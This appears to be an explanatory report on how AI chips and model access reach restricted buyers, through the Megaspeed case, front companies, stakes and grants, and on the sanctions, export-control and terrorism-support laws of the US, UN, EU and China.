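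Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences that included fraud in buying servers. It charged a fifth person and two more companies in November (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026)). The offences carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, may have used both routes. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Between June 2024 and February 2026 it bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia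 that appeared to serve customers in China, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026).

Whether those purchases were legal depends partly on who owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China at the time, the chips needed a licence wherever they went. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton called the company a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned firm and asked the Commerce Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). That month, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

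A customer can also pay for chips without owning them, by prepaying to rent computing power. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person for this, who said such prepayments are common in the industry.

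The most serious allegation is that some of Megaspeed's chips were sent to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Some of the other roughly 50,000 could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI therefore allows that anywhere from none to all of these chips reached China.

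In November 2026, Bloomberg found references to Blackwell hardware in loan documents from a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. One borrower, a service provider to Megaspeed, had pledged a rack of 72 chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan. Gigabyte, which built the rack, traced it to a customer in Malaysia that had received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

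The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after it detected signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. On 24 June BIS officials inspected the company with Alice Huang present, and Singapore's police, who had opened their own case that February, questioned her and took her passport.

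Despite the no-sell listing, Nvidia hardware worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Some of it may have come through other sellers. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*), but it did not explain the later shipments when the New York Times showed it the records.

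Singapore concluded in February 2026 that it had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations it was investigating. It gave her a "stern warning" for knowingly giving police inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to the country. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that police had repeatedly asked the US authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, with limited results. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

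The case became widely known in November 2026, when Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. The affair is relevant to the export case mainly because his schedule included an hour-long meeting with her in July 2025, a few weeks after the no-sell decision. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

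Later that month the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed their investigation in a joint statement and promised to pursue Megaspeed for any crimes they could establish. They announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

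Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It says inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found nothing improper, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that its visits were routine and did not clear anyone of wrongdoing. The company has also hired a US law firm to count its processors. A full count, matched by serial number to the sales records, would show whether any are missing.

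## How can a state pay for access without being the customer?

In arm's-length funding, a state supplies the money while someone else signs the contract, takes delivery or runs the machines. Suppose a ministry in a barred country gives $20 million to a research institute in Singapore, and the institute opens an account with an American model provider. The institute's name, address and bank details are all genuine, so a provider that checks only its customer will see an ordinary research institute. Similarly, someone who counted Megaspeed's processors would not learn whose money paid for them.

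Governments also fund universities, buy shares in technology companies and lend to factories for ordinary reasons. State money is therefore weak evidence that the state is the real customer, and the law usually requires further evidence.

### Four arrangements

A state can buy through a front company that hides the final user. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. He allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government and told the manufacturers that they were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, according to *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One order was for 27 servers containing Nvidia H100s, priced at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination,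 but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

Prosecutors say that Earthmade was also paid indirectly, receiving more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Its bank records would therefore have pointed to Malaysia, as its export documents did. Lui has not stood trial. The claim that the Chinese government was the buyer also needs some caution, because Bloomberg's report of the case, carried by The Straits Times as *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, mentions only "buyers in China".

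A front company can hide a private buyer equally well. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same pattern in four US prosecutions. The front company places the order, the documents name a false recipient, and an intermediary in Southeast Asia forwards the goods to China. One front, in Tampa, Florida, had the name of a real-estate firm. Real businesses can play a similar part. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports a CBS News finding that US-based, Chinese-owned companies had obtained Nvidia chips and leased or sold some to companies in Southeast Asia. A delivery inside the United States is generally not an export, so a seller may have no reason to ask who owns the buyer.

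A state can hide its influence over a company by buying a minority stake. A state-backed fund might buy 15% of the company and leave its private owners and management in place. Outsiders can often look up the shareholding, but not what the managers promised in return. 7Road, the Chinese company that set up Megaspeed, had state investors. Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou. Neither investment shows that officials asked for chips or access to Claude, or knew how the companies got them.

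Sovereign funds also invest in the American AI industry. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, it listed MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, among the first equity funders. The Qatar Investment Authority joined a funding round at Anthropic that September. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Qatar is under a US arms embargo, and a shareholder in a provider has no automatic right to its model weights. But these deals show that state investment of this kind is normal, which makes it good cover for a state that wants access.

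A state can give a laboratory a grant or loan, which hides the purpose of the money because the laboratory buys access in its own name and mixes the state's money with its other funds. Even an honest grant for salaries frees other funds to pay a cloud bill. Only the laboratory sees both the grant and the purchase. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, is a state university, so the state's support is at least public. A private laboratory's grants may be much harder to trace.

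Loans tend to leave better records, because a lender that wants security has to describe it. That is why a rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai appeared in the loan documents that Bloomberg found. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, took some of the data-centre operators' assets as security when it prepaid for computing power. Alibaba is a private company, but a state bank could sign the same kind of contract.

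A state can hide its role by paying a broker or an armed group. A broker makes the purchase for a fee and need not know who supplied the money. The front company in the Supermicro case allegedly used brokers to send servers on to China. Armed groups and hackers use the access themselves. Anthropic called the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign "state-sponsored", which could mean the operators were officials, contractors or criminals paid by the state.

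### What a state gains and loses by delegating

Political scientists have used principal-agent analysis to study similar bargains between states and militant groups. Economists developed it for relationships in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who has its own interests and knows more about the work. In *Agents of Destruction?*, Byman and Kreps (2010) applied it to Iran's sponsorship of Hizballah, Syria's sponsorship of several Palestinian groups, and the Taliban's sponsorship of al-Qaeda. They wanted to explain why states delegate to such groups and how they try to control them, and to find strains in the relationship that counterterrorism officials could exploit.

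*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* describes delegation as a way to save costs that helps most when the principal lacks the agent's expertise. A state that funds rebels also avoids confronting its enemy directly. A ministry gets much the same benefits by funding a start-up in a permitted country. The start-up has engineers and an established relationship with its suppliers, and it does not appear on any list of restricted parties. If the provider discovers the arrangement, it closes the start-up's account, and the ministry can deny involvement.

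A state that gets access through an agent gives up some control over its own policy. It also faces adverse selection, because it must choose the agent without knowing enough about its competence or reliability. This problem is acute when a state buys model access through a relay, since some relays supply a different model from the one they advertise. The agent can also cheat after the state has chosen it. A relay operator can keep the logs, which might reveal what a ministry is working on, and a chip broker can sell to a higher bidder.

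*Delegating Terror* (Berkowitz, 2018) models sponsorship as a decision in which a government weighs strategic and political benefits against risks at home and abroad. For AI, that balance depends on what the state is buying. A state that sponsors a militia needs it to keep fighting, but a laboratory can train a model and hand over the weights once, after which the sponsor no longer depends on it. Paying for API access is more like sponsoring a militia, because the agent has to keep its accounts open and the provider can close them at any time.

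A sponsor can reduce these risks by giving detailed instructions, paying in instalments, asking for reports or putting its own person on the board. These measures leave records and witnesses, so a state that controls its agent closely will find it harder to deny the connection. This is probably the most useful part of the analogy for investigators, because a state that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips will want to confirm that they arrived, and its messages about the delivery are better evidence than the payment.

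### Passive sponsorship

A state can also help without paying anyone. Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, defines passive support as a government's knowing tolerance of a terrorist group's fundraising, recruitment or sanctuary, without direct government aid. Others in the country, such as wealthy merchants or political parties, provide the help, and the government either could stop them or has chosen not to develop the ability to do so. Byman excludes governments that are unaware of the support or that try to stop it and fail. His examples include American tolerance of the Irish Republican Army, so the category is not limited to hostile states.

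Byman's longest example is Saudi Arabia before 2003. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or its senior officials, had funded al-Qaeda, yet a senior US Treasury official called the kingdom the "epicenter" of al-Qaeda's financing. Both could be true because private donors and charities supplied much of the money. The government had no system for supervising charities and, since it did not tax its citizens, often lacked the basic financial data needed to do so. Byman argues that this incapacity was partly a choice, because officials had long known about many of these weaknesses and did little to fix them.

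China's treatment of relay services follows the same pattern, although selling a cut-price programming tool is far less serious than terrorism. Officials know about the relays, since the Ministry of State Security has publicly warned about them, yet few operators are punished for running them without registration. Malaysia fits the pattern less well. Before it began to require re-export permits, it had no permit records that could have revealed diversion, but that does not prove its officials knew chips were leaving. Singapore has charged several people and companies, so it looks more like a government trying to stop the trade.

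Byman warns that the tools governments use against active sponsors often fail against passive ones and can make the problem worse. Saudi tolerance declined under American pressure after September 2001, but fell much further after attacks inside the kingdom killed 34 people in May 2003. If the same is true of relays, Beijing's fear of data leaks may do more to close them than complaints from Washington.

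### When an act counts as the state's own

International law's rules on attribution determine when a state is responsible for something that other people did. In the leading case, Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels who fought the Nicaraguan government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, found in 1986 that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, the main contra force.

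Nicaragua argued that the United States must have decided when the contras launched offensives, because each offensive followed a new release of American money. The judges accepted that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but not that the United States had made each payment in order to start a particular offensive. They also noted that the contras reportedly kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984, which suggested that they did not depend completely on the United States.

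The court concluded that American participation in the financing, training and planning, even if "preponderant or decisive", did not by itself make the contras' killings and kidnappings acts of the United States. They would have been acts of the United States only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, and the court held that its support for the contras was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

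By analogy, a state that pays a laboratory's entire budget does not become the buyer of every API account the laboratory opens. An investigator would need evidence about the particular purchase, such as an official's instruction to collect a certain number of Claude's answers. A grant followed a week later by a large order for computing power would not be enough, just as the timing of the American payments was not enough in 1986.

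The judgment also limits what a court can infer from a state's inaction. The United States had accused Nicaragua of letting weapons cross its territory to rebels in El Salvador. The judges replied that a government's control of its territory does not prove that it knew about unlawful acts there. They noted that the United States had refused to give Nicaragua the details it needed to stop the traffic. They also thought it unreasonable to expect more diligence from Nicaragua than the United States, Honduras and El Salvador had achieved together. Singapore could make a similar argument about chips, since it says it gained little from asking for American help with the Megaspeed investigation.

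In 1999 the appeals chamber of the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide when a foreign state's links to local armed forces turn a civil war into an international one. The judges held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group and does not have to order each operation. But the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, specifies that this control "goes beyond the mere financing and equipping" of the group and includes helping to plan and supervise military operations.

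The looser "overall control" test would not help much with a start-up or a chip broker, because it applies to armed groups with a military structure. For a private individual, or a group without military organisation, the tribunal required specific instructions for the particular act, or the state's public approval afterwards. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest of rulings from the tribunal's successor body, sets out both standards. In 2007 the ICJ declined to use overall control in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, reasoning that the tribunal had developed the test for a different question and that it stretched state responsibility too far.

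Attribution also matters less for AI access than for war crimes. Opening an account under a false name breaches the provider's terms and may break national law, but a state that ordered it would not clearly have violated international law.

### What the terrorism-financing treaty covers

The 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism mostly does not deal directly with states that fund terrorism. Ukraine sued Russia under it in 2017 over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In 2019 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the convention covers financing by any person, including a state official, but not financing by a state. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019* (2019) adds that a state can still breach the convention if it fails to take measures against individual financiers. Falling outside this treaty does not make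 state financing lawful, because Security Council Resolution 1373, from 2001, requires all states to refrain from any support, "active or passive", for people involved in terrorist acts.

In its final judgment, in January 2024, the court again read the convention narrowly. It decided that "funds" means resources of a financial or monetary character, and does not include the means of committing an attack, such as weapons or training camps. *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari* disputes this reading, arguing that the examples in the convention do not limit its broad reference to assets, and that any asset has economic value by definition.

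The disagreement would matter if someone gave a terrorist group access to AI. On the majority's reading, a donor who gives the group $50,000 to rent chips has provided funds, but one who gives it an account with $50,000 of computing credit to plan an attack probably has not, unless the group was meant to sell the credit. The judges also held that a funder must know what the money is for, and that one country's description of a group as terrorist is not enough to prove that knowledge.

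The court found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had failed to investigate information from Ukraine about alleged financiers. It rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention by ten votes to five, according to ICJ's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024). Library of Congress' *International Court of Justice Issues Decision in Terrorism Financing and Racial Discrimination* (2024) attributes the difference to the evidence each duty requires. A state must investigate an allegation that has some substance, but it must freeze money only when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Ukraine's information met only the lower standard.

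### Which arrangements funding alone escapes

BIS and the model providers do not have to meet any of these international tests when they decide whom to exclude. But BIS's headquarters rule for chips and Anthropic's majority-ownership rule also require a stronger link than funding, and only some of the arrangements leave such a link.

| Arrangement | What it hides | Ownership test | Control test |
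|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | The final user | Works only if the real owner is on record | Met if the state directed the purchase, though this is hard to prove |
| Minority stake | Influence over the company | Fails below the ownership threshold | Needs proof of instructions about the purchase |
| Grant or loan | The purpose of the money | Fails, because the funder owns nothing | Needs proof that the funder required the purchase |
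| Payment to a broker | The payer | Usually fails | Met if the broker followed the state's instructions |
| Payment to an armed group | The sponsor | Rarely applies | Money, training and equipment are not enough |

When a state uses a front company or a broker, the main difficulty is proving the case. Somebody has to order the servers and say where they should go, so there are instructions that investigators may find, as prosecutors say they did in Earthmade's emails. Falsifying shipping documents can also be an offence in itself, whoever supplied the money.

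Minority stakes and grants are the main gap, because the state may never have given an instruction. A fund that buys 15% of a laboratory, or a ministry that pays for "research in advanced AI", can reasonably expect the laboratory to look for the best models and chips it can get, without mentioning Claude or Nvidia. If the laboratory then uses a relay service, the state has in practice paid for the access, but neither the ownership test nor the control test is met. The gap is narrower for armed groups than the table suggests, because US law separately punishes people who knowingly give material support to listed terrorist organisations.

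A rule could deny access to any customer that has received money from a barred state. This would close the gap, but it would exclude public universities, companies in which a state fund holds a few shares, and perhaps foreign partners that took one small grant years ago. Companies would have an incentive to hide such funding, and providers would have to investigate the finances of every customer that might have received it.

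For data centres, the BIS rule of November 2026 depends on who receives the trained model instead of who paid for it. A laboratory that accepts a Chinese company's money and delivers the weights to that company would fall under the rule, provided the chip supplier knew about the arrangement. A laboratory that accepts a grant, trains a model for itself and publishes the weights probably would not, even though its funder could download them the same day.

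## Which lists and orders can cut someone off, and what does each one do?

The chip rule of November 2026 sorts customers by where their headquarters are. Most other restrictions work from a published list of names, and the lists differ widely in what they forbid. An American company may not provide a blocked person (someone on the Treasury's main sanctions list) with anything, even a $20 chatbot subscription. A company on the Entity List can generally still buy online services, though a supplier needs a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology. A company on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list can still buy almost everything but cannot sell to the US military.

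The Pentagon put Alibaba on the 1260H list in June 2026, and BIS put Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on the Entity List in November. Neither listing by itself makes it illegal for an American provider to sell the two companies access to a model. But if the Treasury blocked them, every American provider would have to close their accounts at once.

### Blocked persons

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American financial sanctions. Its main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings with foreign parties. The president issues an order describing the targeted conduct, officials decide who fits the description, and OFAC publishes the names. Americans must then freeze any property they hold that belongs to a blocked person, and they may not do business with that person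 without a licence from OFAC.

*Executive Order 13224* (Bush, 2001) created the main terrorism programme twelve days after the attacks of September 2001. It authorises the Secretary of State to name foreigners who have committed terrorist acts or pose a significant risk of doing so. The Treasury Secretary can add anyone who belongs to them, acts for them or gives them "financial, material, or technological support". Everyone named under the order is a Specially Designated Global Terrorist. Americans may not provide them with "funds, goods, or services", even under a contract signed before the listing, and the ban extends to the foreign branches of US companies. Officials give no advance warning, because a person with notice could move the money first.

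API access is a service, so a provider has to cut off a listed customer even if the customer uses the model only for harmless tasks. The order's language on technological support also lets the Treasury sanction intermediaries. The order binds only Americans and people in the United States, but the Treasury could list a foreign relay operator that sold a listed group access to Claude, and that operator would then lose its own American suppliers.

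OFAC runs many sanctions programmes besides those for terrorism. In January 2025 it blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, over its alleged role in hacking American targets. OFAC also enforces embargoes against Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which restrict services to people there even if they are not on any list, with exceptions for some internet communication tools.

OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was breaking these rules. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million over software and services that had reached blocked persons and embargoed countries. Some of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft had not always identified the final customer.

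### Foreign Terrorist Organizations

The State Department keeps a separate list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations under a 1996 law. The Secretary of State decides whom to list after consulting the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary, and can list only foreign organisations, not individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) lists 81 organisations as of September 2025, and the department added about 20 more over the following year. The list includes Hamas, al-Qaeda, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (since 2019), which is part of Iran's armed forces, and Mexican drug cartels (since February 2025).

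Listing an organisation makes it a crime to knowingly give it material support. Its foreign members cannot enter the United States, and the Treasury can order American banks to block its assets.

Most of the organisations are also Specially Designated Global Terrorists, but a group can lose one status and keep the other. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the terrorist-organisation listing of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group whose leader had become Syria's president. It remained a Specially Designated Global Terrorist until 24 August 2026, according to The Tribune's *Syria removed from US State Sponsor of Terrorism list after 47 years* (2026). During those thirteen months, an American provider that sold the group API access without a licence would have broken the sanctions order but would not have committed the crime of supporting a listed organisation.

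BIS also controls re-exports to people and groups on the terrorism lists, so a reseller abroad needs a BIS licence to pass a controlled American chip to one of them, even though the sanctions order would not bind that reseller directly.

### State sponsors of terrorism

The Secretary of State can also designate a country whose government has repeatedly supported acts of international terrorism. Three statutes provide for this, covering export controls, arms exports and foreign aid. Syria came off the list on 24 August 2026, leaving Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

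The U.S. State Department groups the consequences of listing a government into four categories: restrictions on foreign aid, a ban on arms exports, controls on exports of dual-use goods, and miscellaneous financial restrictions. One of the financial restrictions makes it a crime for Americans to conduct financial transactions with the listed government unless Treasury regulations permit them.

The designation adds little to existing restrictions on AI, since the three countries already face OFAC embargoes and BIS requires licences for advanced chips sent to them. It probably matters more to ordinary investors. When Rubio announced Syria's removal, he said it would clear the last major barriers to private investment. China and Russia have never been on the list, so the American rules that affect their access to AI are mostly export controls.

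### Country Group D:5 and the Entity List

BIS maintains both of these lists under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo and largely follows the State Department's decisions about weapons. Besides China, Iran and North Korea, it includes Cambodia, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Nicaragua and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Katten. The headquarters rule for chips therefore applies to a hospital-software company in Beirut as well as to an army contractor in Beijing. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way.

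Separate licence rules apply to chips by destination. Chips sent to about 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence, but they must report monthly. A Brazilian bank's supplier now needs a licence because of the bank's location, unlike the supplier of a Chinese-owned company in France, which needs one because of the buyer's parent company.

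The Entity List names companies, universities, institutes and people. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Anyone, anywhere in the world, who wants to send a listed party the items covered by its entry must apply for a licence, which BIS often refuses. Many entries cover everything under the EAR, including goods far less sensitive than AI chips.

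The list can also hinder a company's attempts to make its own chips. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese companies over their work on AI and advanced chips. It also restricted foundries worldwide, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, from supplying listed parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A listed Chinese company therefore could not simply send its chip designs to a factory in Taiwan.

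BIS also threatens to list intermediaries. It warned in May 2025 that a foreign company could be added to the list if it trains an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country and the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*). That warning could apply to a training contractor in a third country even if it never ships a chip.

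Neither list has generally covered online services, because export law applies to items, meaning goods, software and technology. When an American provider sends an unpublished model's weights to a listed company, it exports an item and needs a licence. When it keeps the weights on its own servers and returns answers, it has usually exported nothing that the Entity List restricts. BIS can also require a single supplier to get a licence for a stated transaction, without listing anyone, by sending that supplier an is-informed letter.

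### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish the names of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The June 2026 list named 188 companies, up from roughly 130, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action.

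Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts directly with these companies, as Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports. From June 2027 the ban will also cover their goods and services bought through other contractors. Companies on the list can also lose access to some research funding. These measures limit what the US government buys from Alibaba or pays it to do, but not what Alibaba buys from Google or OpenAI.

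The Pentagon's list is also a poor guide to which customers are dangerous. Only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, qualify (Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*). The list therefore includes BYD, which makes electric cars, but would leave out a Chinese military laboratory with no American business. Its practical effect is mostly as a signal to investors and other agencies, who often expect tougher measures to follow.

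### United Nations and European lists

The UN Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida list binds every member state, and through national law it reaches companies that the American lists do not bind, such as a Singaporean company selling Singaporean goods to a foreign buyer. The list grew out of Resolution 1267, which the Council passed in 1999 against the Taliban. A committee of all fifteen Council members decides by consensus, so China and the United States must both accept a new name. Governments must freeze the assets of those on the list, stop them from travelling and keep weapons from them.

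The asset freeze also covers computing, because Resolution 2253 (2015) applies it to economic resources "of every kind", including those used for internet hosting and related services. This is much broader than the ICJ's reading of "funds" in the terrorism-financing treaty. Singapore has to enforce the freeze, although it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But the list covers only ISIL, al-Qaeda and their associates, so it does not include most of the users that American AI restrictions target.

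The European Union has had its own terrorist list since December 2001. Member state governments decide unanimously, in the Council of the EU, who is on it. People and companies in the EU must freeze the assets of anyone listed and may not make funds or economic resources available to them. A server full of chips is an economic resource. It is less clear whether API access counts as one, because the only services the regulation explicitly bans are financial. A European developer such as Mistral, in France, would be unwise to assume that API access is allowed.

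### China's lists and its draft controls on AI

China's commerce ministry can restrict foreign parties by name in two ways. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, it can put foreign importers and end users on a control list and bar Chinese exporters from sending them controlled items. It can also use its Unreliable Entity List, created the same year, to bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there.

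On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft with 40 additions to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would apply whoever the customer is. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need an export licence. The ministries opened the draft to comment but required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim registration system.

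Press accounts differ on which models China's export curbs would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a single test, which a model meets if it was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story, describes two tiers. China would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of other models with 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The two-tier account fits better with the division into bans and licences.

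Under the draft, installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. If the Chinese provider owned those servers, the licence could be automatic. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain or foreign users' access through a website, an app or an API. An American company could therefore keep using a large Chinese model through its developer's own service, but the developer might need a licence to install an unpublished version in the American company's data centre.

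The two governments now have nearly opposite systems. The United States controls chips closely but no longer has an export classification for model weights, while China has proposed a control on weights. Neither government's standing rules generally cover ordinary use of a model over the internet by customers who are not under financial sanctions.

### What each instrument does to models and chips

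The table shows what each list or order does on its own. A customer may fall under several of them, and a provider's terms of use may be stricter than any.

| Instrument | Who decides | Effect on model access | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC blocked persons, including Specially Designated Global Terrorists | Treasury, with the State Department for some names | Americans may not provide any without a licence | Americans may not supply any without a licence |
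| Foreign Terrorist Organizations | Secretary of State | Knowingly providing it is a crime | Knowingly supplying them is a crime |
| State sponsors of terrorism | Secretary of State | Little beyond the OFAC embargoes | Suppliers need a licence, as they already do under D:5 |
| Entity List | Committee of US departments | Generally none for online use; unpublished weights need a licence | Suppliers need a licence for items the entry covers |
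| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | None | None directly |
| Country Group D:5 | BIS, largely following US arms embargoes | None for ordinary online use | Suppliers need a licence for these countries, for their companies anywhere, and for data centres that rent those companies large amounts of computing power |
| UN ISIL and Al-Qaida list | Security Council committee | Member states must deny economic resources, including those for internet hosting | Member states must deny them |
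| EU terrorist list | Council of the EU | Unclear for API access | People in the EU may not supply them |
| China's control list and Unreliable Entity List | Chinese commerce ministry | Possible if the ministry bans trade with the company | Chinese suppliers may not send controlled items |
| China's draft AI controls | Two Chinese ministries | Online use exempt; transferring or installing a covered model abroad needs a licence or is banned | Some chip-design technology needs a licence or is banned |

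### When the customer is a front for a listed group

The Revolutionary Guard is both an arm of the Iranian state and a Foreign Terrorist Organization, so criminal terrorism law would apply to an ordinary sale of API access to a front company working for it. Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* describes the two relevant offences as central to the Justice Department's terrorism prosecutions.

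They share a definition of material support, which covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", except medicine and religious materials. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists money, training, communications equipment and expert advice as examples. An API account, computing credit and a rack of chips would all fit the definition. It is therefore broader than the financing treaty, which probably leaves out computing credit.

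Section 2339B of the federal criminal code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, makes it a crime to knowingly support a group listed as a Foreign Terrorist Organization. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies as a result. The supporter must know that the group is listed or that it has engaged in terrorism, but need not intend to help with an attack. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law against people who wanted to teach two listed groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. An AI provider could not defend itself by showing that a listed group had used its model only to translate leaflets.

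Suppose an engineering company in Dubai buys API access and passes it on to the Revolutionary Guard. As long as the American provider believes it is serving only the company, it does not commit the crime of knowingly supporting the Guard. It may still owe OFAC a civil penalty, because the service benefited a blocked organisation.

The provider's position changes if its security team finds evidence of the real user, perhaps because the accounts share payment details with a known front. If the company confirms the connection and keeps the account open, its employees risk prosecution. Employees who suspect the connection and avoid looking further also risk prosecution, because American courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. The hard cases are those in which a few signals point to the Guard but a genuine engineering company could have produced all of them. The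 statute does not specify how much suspicion is enough.

The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the support without waiting for a conviction. The law also applies outside the United States, so a foreign relay operator who knowingly sold the Guard access to an American model could face charges if the offence affected US commerce or if the operator later travelled to the United States. American banks that discover they hold a listed group's money must keep hold of it and report it to the Treasury.

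Section 2339A applies even if no listed organisation is involved. It covers anyone who provides support knowing or intending that it will be used to prepare or carry out one of many specified crimes, including using biological weapons and destroying aircraft. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies. The offence also covers anyone who conceals the source or ownership of the support with the same knowledge or intent, so it could apply to the people running a front even when the group behind them is too new to be on any list.

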